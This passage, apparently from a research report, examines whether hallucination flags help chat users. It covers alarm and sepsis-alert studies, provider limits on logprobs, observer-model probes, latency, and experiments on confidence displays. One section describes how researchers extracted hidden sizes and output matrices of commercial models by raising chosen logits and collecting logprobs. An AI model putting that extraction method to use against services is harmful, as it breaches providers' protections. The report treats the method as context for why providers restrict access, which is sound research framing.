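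Rein and colleagues also looked for a cutoff in precision and found none. Precision was not reliably related to whether an aid helped (a correlation of 0.18, p = 0.34). Only 2 of the 12 studies showed people doing worse with an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one appears to be the gauge experiment.

Some aids helped people a lot even though most of their cues were wrong. In a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes, only 23% of the cues were right, yet people did much better with them than without. Volunteers who screened images of baggage also did better with cues that were right 47% of the time. In these experiments people had only one task, and a glance at the marked spot may have been enough to dismiss a false cue. The effort of checking a cue seems to matter at least as much as precision.

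*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have used software alarms on a large scale for years, and one of them, the Epic Sepsis Model, resembles a hallucination flag quite closely. Sold by the health records company Epic Systems, it uses a patient's record to calculate how likely the patient is to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to a summary by the NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of patients. If 18% of stays also set off an alert, that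 is about 6,900 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites the same 12%, and gives a range of 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments generally.

Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each so that recall was 60%:

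| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere. On the same patients and at the same recall, the old version had a precision of only 7% to 14%. But most of the new version's alerts are still false, largely because of the low base rate. MetroHealth had the best AUC and the lowest false positive rate, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

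These AUCs are close to those of the best hallucination probes, so the precision figures are a fair guess for a flag on a model that gets 2% to 6% of details wrong.

The figures also depend on what counts as one alarm. The table counts each visit once. Epic's software updates every patient's score every 15 minutes, and when Wong and colleagues counted each score above the threshold separately, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. They recommend silencing repeat alerts, and simulated doing so for eight hours after each alert. A flag that marks the same doubtful name every time it appears in an answer creates the same problem of repeat alerts.

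Earlier tests of the sepsis model also show why B should exclude errors the user would have caught anyway. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could flag patients whom doctors were already treating. Wong and colleagues name this as a possible reason for its poor results. The new version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

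By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. This is weak evidence that users tolerate a precision of 20%, because hospital managers, not the nurses and doctors who get the alerts, buy the software. Most evidence on how clinicians respond to alerts comes from warnings about harmful drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these warnings, with rates in individual studies from 55% to 96%.

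The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people stop reading alerts because so many are irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that causes clinicians to miss true alerts too. But an override rate of 80% doesn't prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override can be a sound decision, for instance when an alert repeats an earlier one or the clinician already knows of an exception. If 80% of alerts were irrelevant, clinicians would be right to override that 80%. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate varied from 3.2% to over 90%, which is too wide a range to support any general conclusion about how clinicians behave. Only five of the studies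 examined patient outcomes.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a way to detect alert fatigue, which was to count alerts. They propose a better measure, a significant and lasting drop in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. A chat product could adopt it by tracking how often users check correct flags each month. This needs labels for a sample of flags, which a calibration audit already provides.

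### From alarms to underlined text

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* distinguishes interruptive alerts, which break into a clinician's work, from passive ones, such as icons that the clinician has to choose to look at. A highlighted phrase in a chat window is passive. Users don't have to click it away, so a false highlight is little trouble to anyone who ignores it.

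If a flag is easy to ignore, users may ignore it even when it is right. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often three levels of alert stopped a questionable prescription at one hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9%, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 0.99% (517 of 52,146). The comparison exaggerates the effect of intrusiveness, because the hospital used reminders for the least risky problems, which doctors had less reason to fix. Still, a passive flag that 99% of users ignored would be nearly useless, however precise it was.

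Other differences make the direction hard to predict. A chat user has more time than a pilot, which should make false flags less harmful. But each false flag wastes more effort, because checking a citation takes minutes, while students in the gauge experiment could reread the gauge in seconds. The students also saw the screen turn green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right, whereas a chat user who ignores a flag may never learn whether it was justified. Distrust might therefore build up more slowly than in a cockpit, and misplaced trust might last longer. The alarm studies show what can go wrong, but only experiments with highlighted text can show how often it does.

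### The passage without a flag

An entity is less likely to be wrong if the detector doesn't flag it. In the example with 5 fabrications among 50 entities, the chance of error is 10% before the detector runs and 3.6% for an unflagged entity. Readers are misled if they assume that unflagged entities are always correct.

Suppose a reader checks only the flagged entities and always spots an error when checking. The reader then catches 3.5 of the 5 fabrications in eight checks, compared with 0.8 for eight random checks. This is a big improvement for someone who would otherwise have checked little. A reader who would have checked all 50 entities saves 42 checks but misses 1.5 fabrications. Readers who used to catch more than 70% of errors, who are often those with the most at stake, will catch fewer if they check only the flagged entities.

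Raising the threshold to spare users false alarms makes the absence of a flag even less informative. If 1 entity in 50 is fabricated, the strict setting that makes half the flags correct lowers the risk for an unflagged entity only from 2% to 1.6%. Most answers then have no flags and look as if they have passed a check, though the absence of flags is almost no evidence that they are accurate.

Misconceptions a model learned in training are among the hardest errors to detect, so they are overrepresented among the errors that go unflagged. Readers may well hold the same misconceptions, so they often wouldn't think to question them.

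People can learn to distrust an aid's silence if they know that it misses failures. In the gauge experiment, students with the miss-prone aid accepted its silence on only 5% of the failures it missed, but they had been told that it missed failures, and feedback after every trial reminded them. Their distrust also extended to trials in which nothing was wrong, where they accepted the aid's silence only 82% of the time, compared with 92% for students whose aid gave false alarms.

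A chat product could at least warn users beside the flags that its detector misses about three invented names or dates in ten, using a figure measured on its own traffic. It should also show which text the detector has scored. A probe trained on names and dates may give no meaningful score to a faulty argument or an omitted side effect, so an unmarked answer with one of those problems hasn't passed any check for it. Putting a green tick on everything below the threshold would hide the difference between checked and unchecked text.

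## Who can compute the signal, and how fast

The fourth premise is that the builder can compute the score in time. For a company that runs its own models, such as OpenAI or Google, this is mainly an engineering problem. But many products come from companies that send text to a provider's service, and these services don't return the numbers needed to compute the most accurate signals.

### Three levels of access

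A builder may have access to a model's hidden states, to its logprobs, or only to its text. This determines which signals the builder can compute:

| Signal | What it needs | Provider of a closed model | Company using a closed model | Company running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model that wrote the answer | Hidden states | Yes | No | Yes, if its software exposes them |
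| Entropy | Probabilities of all possible tokens | Yes | Roughly, if the service returns the likeliest alternatives | Yes, at least roughly |
| Perplexity | Logprobs of the tokens written | Yes | If the service returns them | Yes |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe on an observer model | Text, and a second model to read it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

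Kramár and colleagues could train probes on Gemini because they work at Google, but a company that uses Gemini through an API can't repeat their experiment. Google could run a hallucination probe and return one score per token, which would reveal little about the hidden states. OpenAI already does something similar for harmful content. According to its *Changelog* (2026), developers have been able since June to request an answer together with moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer. No major provider seems to offer a hallucination score this way.

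A company that downloads an open-weight model can in principle read all its internal values, but the software that serves the model may not return them. *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, describes the company's serving program, TGI, which can return the logprob of each generated token and those of the most likely alternatives, but not normally the full set of logits. To run a probe, developers would have to add code that reads the hidden state after a chosen layer. It makes sense for that code to compute the score too, so that the server sends out one number instead of thousands.

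According to the same thread, the program returns logprobs for prompt tokens only if the operator turned on an extra option at launch. This matters for observer models because the text they read, which another model wrote, is part of their prompt.

### What the providers return

Access to logprobs on Gemini models has been erratic since July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, as a way to build more reliable applications. Developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them without any announcement. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer described requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that worked at first but later produced an error.

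In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing support was a bug or a decision. By then, Gemini 2.5 Flash was returning logprobs again. The answer, in August 2026, was that 3.x models no longer return them and that this is "WAI" (working as intended).

OpenAI's policy on logprobs depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote the error from the original GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of each token they wrote. Requests for two or more alternatives per token caused server errors in GPT-5.2 and later, so a product could compute perplexity but not entropy. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error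 from GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests a fault rather than a policy.

The strongest GPT-6 models don't return logprobs. OpenAI's changelog lists the lack of logprobs among the changes that came with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove logprob requests whenever reasoning is on, and they can't turn reasoning off in Astra or the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so these three presumably still return logprobs when reasoning is off.

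Anthropic's main interface for Claude had no logprobs setting in 2025, so companies building on Claude had to work from its text. Services that host open-weight models for other companies have often returned logprobs, but customers who want hidden states generally have to run the model themselves.

Developers can lose a hallucination flag by upgrading to a better model. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had used logprobs as a confidence score for answers based on retrieved documents, but had to drop them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because after a chain of reasoning, the probabilities of the tokens in the answer the customer sees are a poor guide to whether it is right. Some models provide logprobs again when reasoning is turned off, but those logprobs are for a different and probably worse answer.

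### Why providers hold logprobs back

Neither Google's reply nor OpenAI's guide gives a reason. One likely reason is that logprobs can reveal part of the model.

A model computes its logits by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix W. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If an outsider collects the full list of 100,000 logits for each of 5,000 prompts, at most 4,096 of the lists can be linearly independent, and the others are weighted sums of those. The number of independent lists gives the size of the hidden state, which providers usually keep secret. The lists also determine W up to a change of coordinates.

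In 2024, researchers used the logprobs returned by commercial services to recover the hidden-state sizes of several models and the final matrix of some small ones. Each request returned only a few logprobs, but callers could also raise the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers raised one set of tokens after another until every token had appeared among those few, which let them reconstruct the full list. Providers then restricted callers' ability to combine logprobs with raised logits.

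This is a good reason for limiting access to the logprobs of alternative tokens and control over logits, but a weaker one for withholding the logprobs of the tokens the model wrote, which are all that perplexity needs.

Providers may also worry that competitors will train models to imitate theirs. Probabilities make better training material than text alone because they show what else the model might have written. This concern applies to every model, though, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI would return logprobs with reasoning off and refuse them with reasoning on.

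A participant in the GPT-5 thread, guessing from outside OpenAI, suggests that the company had for some time returned altered probabilities that hid special tokens, and then dropped the feature. If so, the logprobs customers used to get were not exactly the ones the model used.

### Repeating the question

A company that can see only a model's text can still ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. For reasoning models, this may be the best signal available from outside, because Welch and colleagues found that agreement ranked errors on mathematics problems much better than answer probabilities did.

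Generating extra answers to compare is expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 200-token question with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs about 10 cents. Ten more answers add just over a dollar, not counting the cost of a second model to compare them. A legal product might accept that for one important question, but a free chat product can't afford it for every message.

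Astra also doesn't accept a custom temperature, so the builder can't control how much the answers vary, unlike in the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy. The builder has to rely on the provider's fixed setting to produce enough variety.

Drawing the extra answers from a smaller model is much cheaper. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra, so ten Luna answers cost a tenth as much as one Astra answer of the same length. But disagreement among Luna's answers measures Luna's uncertainty, and Astra may reliably answer questions that Luna can't. The product would then raise false alarms on the questions for which the company pays for the better model.

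### Asking the model how sure it is

Builders can get verbalised confidence from any model with very little effort or compute. They can ask the model to put a probability beside each claim as it writes, or send the finished answer back and ask whether anything in it is wrong.

In earlier work, Obeso and colleagues got much lower AUCs on long answers by asking a model than by probing. Rathmayr and colleagues also got much lower AUCs by asking, in their case asking observer models whether any part of an answer lacked support in the retrieved documents. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the AUC rose from 0.66 at 3 billion parameters to 0.73 at 14 billion. The smallest Qwen2.5 model almost never answered yes, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing.

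These figures are a lower limit on what the method can do. The team wrote one prompt and didn't adapt it to any of the models, and today's leading models are far better at reading than a 14B model from 2024. Results also improved with size within the Qwen family, which suggests that a stronger model would do better.

However, the test scored each statement by the observer's probability for the token "Yes", which many builders can't see. A company with text-only access gets just "Yes" or "No", so it can't adjust a threshold to trade recall against false alarms. It can ask for a number instead, but models tend to repeat a few round values. If half of all statements come back as "95% sure", no threshold can separate the wrong ones in that group from the right ones.

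A builder could also leave the model's uncertainty in the answer as hedged phrases. This would need no threshold, but the hedging would have its own effect on readers.

### A second model that reads the answer

A company that can't access a closed model's hidden states can use those of a separate observer model, which needs only the closed model's text. The company runs a small open-weight model on its own hardware as the observer, feeds it the closed model's answer, and applies a probe to the observer's hidden states.

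Rathmayr and colleagues developed this idea for answers based on retrieved documents, and call the result a Grounding Probe. It works like this:

1. Join the documents, the question and the finished answer into one text.
2. Run the observer over the text once, without letting it write anything, and take the hidden states at a layer near the middle.
3. Average the hidden states over the tokens of the answer.
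4. Rescale the average, compress it to 512 numbers, and compute a probability with a linear probe.

The average leaves out the documents and the question because the observer reads from left to right. Its hidden states for that text are the same whatever answer follows, so they can't be used to tell whether the answer has support. Reading a single token near the end of the answer instead of averaging lowered the AUC by 0.10 to 0.12. Using the last layer instead of a middle one lowered it by 0.05 to 0.08.

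Rescaling, compressing and weighting are all linear operations, so after training they combine into one set of weights, w̃, and one constant, b̃:

p = σ(w̃ · h + b̃)

Here h is the averaged hidden state. Once the observer has processed the text, the rest is one dot product, which takes less than half a millisecond.

The team fitted a probe for each of four observers and tested it on 2,700 answers by six models. For comparison, they ran LettuceDetect, a text classifier with 396 million parameters in its large version, which marks unsupported passages and learned from the same human labels. The times are for an A100, a data-centre chip that came out in 2020:

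| Detector | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (large) | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 | 119 ms |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect and 3B probe, averaged | 0.915 | 0.809 | at least 81 ms |
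| LettuceDetect and 14B probe, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

LettuceDetect is the fairest comparison because, like the probe and unlike a prompted model, it was trained on labelled examples. The best probe beats it by only 0.03 in AUC and does worse at the default threshold. A text classifier can therefore achieve most of the probe's performance without access to a large model's hidden states. But the two make different mistakes, and a weighted average of their scores beats either one by a clear margin. The probe helps most on summaries, where its AUC is 0.84 against LettuceDetect's 0.75.

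A Grounding Probe also gives only one score for the whole answer. That score could support a banner above the text, but it can't show which sentence to check. LettuceDetect marks passages, so a product that underlines words would still need it or a similar tool.

The headline figures somewhat overstate performance because they pool answers from six models with very different error rates. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 55.8%. A detector that only recognised which model wrote each answer, and ranked answers by that model's error rate, would get an AUC of about 0.72 on this test. A product normally uses one model, so the average of the six per-model AUCs is a better guide. It is 0.857 for the 14B probe and 0.896 for the probe combined with LettuceDetect.

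All six models also supplied training examples. The team therefore refitted the probe six times, each time leaving out one model's answers, to test whether it works on a model absent from its training data. The other five models had answered the same questions from the same documents, which could have made the results misleading. When the team removed those documents from training too, the AUC changed by −0.018 to +0.013 depending on the model, and by −0.003 on average.

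This result is good evidence that one probe can serve several models of the same generation, but all six models tested date from 2023. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test newer models, whose unsupported claims are rarer and perhaps harder to spot. The probe did worst on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models with the fewest errors.

Rathmayr and colleagues don't measure how much accuracy is lost by reading another model's hidden states instead of those of the model that wrote the answer. Obeso and colleagues had found a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when one model read another's answers. LUMINA, a detector that estimates how much an answer draws on the documents and how much on the model's memory, had a reported score of 0.857 on answers by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. On answers by the same two models, the Grounding Probe averaged 0.818 alone and 0.865 combined with LettuceDetect, so Rathmayr and colleagues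 claim no improvement in accuracy.

The observer cuts off texts longer than 4,096 tokens, and the longest test example was about two thirds of that, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works on a 60-page contract. All the texts were in English. Changing the observer means extracting the hidden states again and fitting a new probe, which takes under an hour per model once the labels exist. The method also requires documents to compare the answer with. When a chatbot answers a factual question without retrieving any, the observer can use only the knowledge stored in its own weights, and a 3B model stores far less knowledge than the closed model it is checking.

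### How long each check takes

Reading a signal from a model that is already running takes very little time. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token it writes, and a linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers adds 4,096 more.

In April 2026, Salehmohamed and colleagues published timings for Llama 2 7B with five probes, all much larger than a linear probe. Writing an answer took 4.33 seconds on average over 50 examples. Scoring it took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, at most 0.15% of the total.

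Moving hidden states off the chip may take more time than the probe's arithmetic. These probes read every layer for up to 96 tokens, so each answer came with 25 megabytes of hidden states. A busy server that moved this much data for each of several thousand users would probably slow down. The benchmark has no run in which the model writes without saving its hidden states, so it can't be used to measure the slowdown. A linear probe on one layer needs 8 kilobytes per token, and a server that computes the score on the chip only has to send out one number.

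Salehmohamed and colleagues point out that a hidden state exists before the model commits to the next token, so a probe might warn of an error before it appears. This can work for only some errors. In the sotorasib example, the model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one, but the hidden state before the choice is the same in both cases. The probe can detect that a risky choice is coming, but not which variant the model will name. To score the chosen token, the software must wait until the model has processed it, which happens while the model writes the next one. At 50 tokens a second, the delay is 20 milliseconds, too short for a reader to notice.

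An observer takes longer because a whole second model has to read the text. One A100 checking answers one at a time could process about 1,000 a minute with the 3B observer or 300 with the 14B one. A product with ten million answers a day would need about 7 A100s for the smaller observer and 23 for the larger, though batching answers should reduce these numbers.

The combined detector's times assume that both parts run in parallel without slowing each other down. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran them on two chips in one machine, detection took 33% longer than assumed, which would put the more accurate version at about 260 milliseconds. That is still much faster than repeated sampling, which takes seconds even when all the answers are generated in parallel, because the product has to wait for the slowest answer and then compare them all.

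### Cheap checks first

A cascade checks every answer with a detector that needs little compute, and uses a more compute-intensive one only when the first result is inconclusive. Suppose a provider scores every answer with a probe and draws ten extra samples for each of the 10% that remain uncertain. The average compute is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 times that of generating one answer, compared with 11 times if the provider drew extra samples for every answer. A company using a closed model could do the same with an observer as the first stage.

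The first stage limits what the cascade can catch. If the 10% of answers that go on to the second stage contain 60% of the errors, even a perfect second stage will miss the other 40%. Sampling also works poorly as a second stage when the model repeats the same misconception every time. Even if the probe flags such an answer, ten identical samples could cause the system to remove the correct flag. A web search would work better for these errors, but it would be slower.

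Rathmayr and colleagues tried a cascade in which LettuceDetect scored every answer and the observer's score replaced LettuceDetect's when that score was inconclusive. This raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 over LettuceDetect alone, but the best F1 at any threshold fell by 0.03 to 0.04. The two detectors use the scale differently, so no single threshold suited both. Giving each detector its own threshold might have helped. The team instead ran both detectors on every answer and averaged the scores, which was more accurate and was practical because neither is slow. A cascade is more useful when the second stage takes ten times as much compute as generating the answer.

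### Flags that arrive late

Most chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose the model writes a 400-word answer at 40 words a second, so it finishes after 10 seconds. An adult reads about four words a second, so by then the user has reached about the fortieth word. A score from an observer arrives a fraction of a second later, when the user still has about nine tenths of the answer left to read.

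Checking individual claims by sampling takes much longer. The software has to wait for the finished answer, extract the claims, write questions about them, sample new answers and compare them, and most of these steps depend on the one before. If this takes another 20 seconds, the user has read 120 words before any flag appears. Many users skip to the number they wanted and copy it. A flag that appears 20 seconds after a one-sentence reply is useless unless the user is still there.

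A builder can avoid this by holding the text back until the check is complete, but the user then waits just over 10 seconds for any text with an observer, or 30 seconds with sampling. OpenAI already accepts delays for some risks. Its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 warns developers that generation may pause for several seconds while classifiers review the output for cyber and biology misuse. These pauses affect only some requests, and a pause to prevent serious misuse is easier to justify than one to check a date in a biography.

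Scoring each sentence as it finishes is a compromise. An observer can reuse its processing of the documents and process only the new sentence, so each check should take less time than checking the full answer. But Grounding Probes trained its probe on averages over complete answers, and scores for single sentences may fall on a different scale, so the builder would need labelled sentences to refit the probe. Until its score arrives, a sentence looks the same as one that has passed, unless the product shows that the check is still running.

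## How users interpret a confidence display, and what it does to trust

The fifth premise is that users who see flags make better decisions. Many studies instead ask people how much they trust a system, but a display can change their reported trust without improving their decisions.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or rejects an answer. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured these behaviours, and defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

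Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. A user accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, and looks up the rest, which leaves 16 errors. The product then adds a confidence display that looks professional but carries no information. The user trusts the product more, accepts 90% of each kind, and ends up worse informed, with 18 errors. With a useful display, the user might still accept 80 answers, but 76 would be right and only 4 wrong, and a questionnaire might show no change in trust.

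In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that an AI's advice helped people less when its stated confidence was miscalibrated, although trust ratings didn't differ significantly between groups. They asked 126 people which of three American cities a photograph showed. Each person guessed, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and could then change the guess. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only about a quarter of those shown a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the calibrated group, but by only 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident one.

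In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them the correct answers during ten practice questions. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, but the gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not significantly better than before. The warning may have led people to overcorrect, because its example described an AI with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one.

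Users' willingness to rely on a tool can also change independently of their trust in it. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. Showing a range instead of a single figure raised trust, although the researchers had expected it to lower trust by making errors visible. Hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little.

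### Four readings of "85% confident"

A percentage can guide reliance only if people know what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects. One answer carried a high-confidence mark, such as "85%", and another a low one, such as "30%". The interviewees understood the figure in at least four ways. For an answer containing 20 facts, these readings lead to different expectations:

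| Reading of "85% confident" | What the reader expects | What seems worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | Probably no errors | Depends on the stakes |
| The share of the answer that is right | 17 true facts and 3 false ones | Every fact, to find the three |
| Agreement with a source | A mostly faithful summary | Whether the source is any good |
| Proof that the system has checked | Few errors, if any | Nothing |

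Several people switched interpretations during the same interview. The last of these interpretations is the most dangerous, because users who hold it take a warning about uncertainty as a reason not to check the answer.

The builder may also have confused the chance that each fact is right with the chance that the whole answer is right. Suppose a calibrated probe gives each of the 20 facts in an answer an 85% chance of being right. On average three will be wrong, and if errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 4%. Printing the average score as "85% confident" above the answer would be reasonable if users took it as the share of facts likely to be right, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as the chance that the whole answer is right.

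Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. One wanted the figure for a drug question to be 100%, which a calibrated system could rarely show. Others objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of how it was calculated.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidance, advises designers to work out what their confidence values mean before choosing how to present them, and to turn them into suggestions for action where possible. For example, marking a single date with the words "check this date" would avoid much of the ambiguity. One interviewee similarly proposed putting the doubtful parts in bold. Interviews with eight young people can show that these readings exist, but not how common each one is.

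Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, compared with 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. People more often searched online, opened the sources the chatbot gave, or looked at what others had written.

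People might still pay attention to a flag. Asking for a confidence rating takes an extra step that many users have probably never thought of, and the verbalised confidence they get back is often a poor guide anyway. The survey suggests that people look for evidence outside the model when they doubt an answer, so a flag that links to a source would fit that habit better than a confidence number alone.

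### One screenshot, 5,151 people

To measure the effect of different displays, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a single screenshot of a chatbot conversation. They assigned people at random to one of six conditions:

- no indicator
- a label under the answer that read high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a more prominent speech bubble with the high or low rating
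- icons of sources
- source icons together with confident or doubtful wording in the answer, such as "Plant experts agree"

People saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block in a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. In half of the conditions, the answer was wrong. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or recommended five times the correct starting dose. After viewing the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, people rated the answer's accuracy, whether they had enough information to judge it, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it. They then learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust and impression again.

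Before that, the choice of indicator accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in any rating. Labels and source icons earned slightly more trust than percentages, although the interviewees had preferred percentages. Warren and colleagues did not report a significant difference between any indicator and the screenshot without one.

That comparison could miss a real effect, because each confidence condition combines people who saw a high rating with people who saw a low one. If the first group trusted the answer more and the second trusted it less, the average could match the control group's even though the display worked as intended.

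Comparing high with low confidence ratings is a better test, and the effect was still small. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and answers marked with low confidence at 3.62. The lower score is closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate", so people still found the answers mostly credible despite the warning. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so without help people could hardly tell them apart.

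Warren and colleagues also write that confidence indicators seemed less effective on the medical question, where users most want them. Their tests give little support for this, because topic didn't significantly change how the confidence level affected perceived accuracy or the change in trust. People did trust the medical answers less overall.

Confidence scores also had modest effects in software for breast cancer care. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that a low score reduced trust compared with no score, while a high score made no significant difference.

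Once people knew whether the chatbot had been right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in it or their impression of it. Correctness alone now accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust. This is to be expected, because people who have just learned whether an answer is right no longer need an estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence of a flag's value in ordinary use, where users aren't told the right answer soon afterwards.

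The design also limits what the experiment can show about a real product. Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence levels themselves, so a wrong answer was as likely to get a high rating as a right one, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the rating. They measured attitudes from one static screenshot and didn't ask participants to make a decision. They collected the data between March and June 2025, and expectations of chatbots may have changed since. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which has its own chatbot and so has a commercial interest in how much people trust chatbots.

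### The confident mistake

Warren and colleagues base their main design advice on the finding that high confidence on a wrong answer reduced trust more than low confidence on a right one. They suggest that a confident error is especially harmful because it breaks an expectation that the indicator created. Interviewees had similarly described low confidence on a right answer as confusing but acceptable, while one said that a confident error would probably make him stop using AI.

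Part of this asymmetry is simply the difference between wrong and right answers. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when people learned that the answer was wrong, and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. To see what the confidence rating added, one has to compare high with low ratings for answers of the same kind. Working back from the reported test statistics, and assuming groups of equal size, gives roughly these changes in trust:

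| | High confidence shown | Low confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was wrong | −1.54 | −1.30 |
| Answer was right | +0.42 | +0.49 |

A low rating on a right answer didn't lower trust in this sense, while a high rating on a wrong answer added about 0.24 points to an already large fall in trust. The interaction behind this pattern accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation.

Even those 0.24 points may overstate the damage, because they measure the change between people's first and second trust ratings, and people who saw high confidence probably started with more trust to lose. If seeing high confidence raised initial trust by 0.15 points, as it did perceived accuracy, their final trust would be only about 0.1 points below that of people who saw low confidence on the same wrong answer. By the same calculation, people who saw low confidence on a right answer would end about 0.1 points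 below those who saw high confidence, so the two kinds of misleading display would do about equal harm.

### Trust over many rounds

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested whether the damage lasts, which one screenshot can't show. Their study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game of 60 rounds. In each round, people saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

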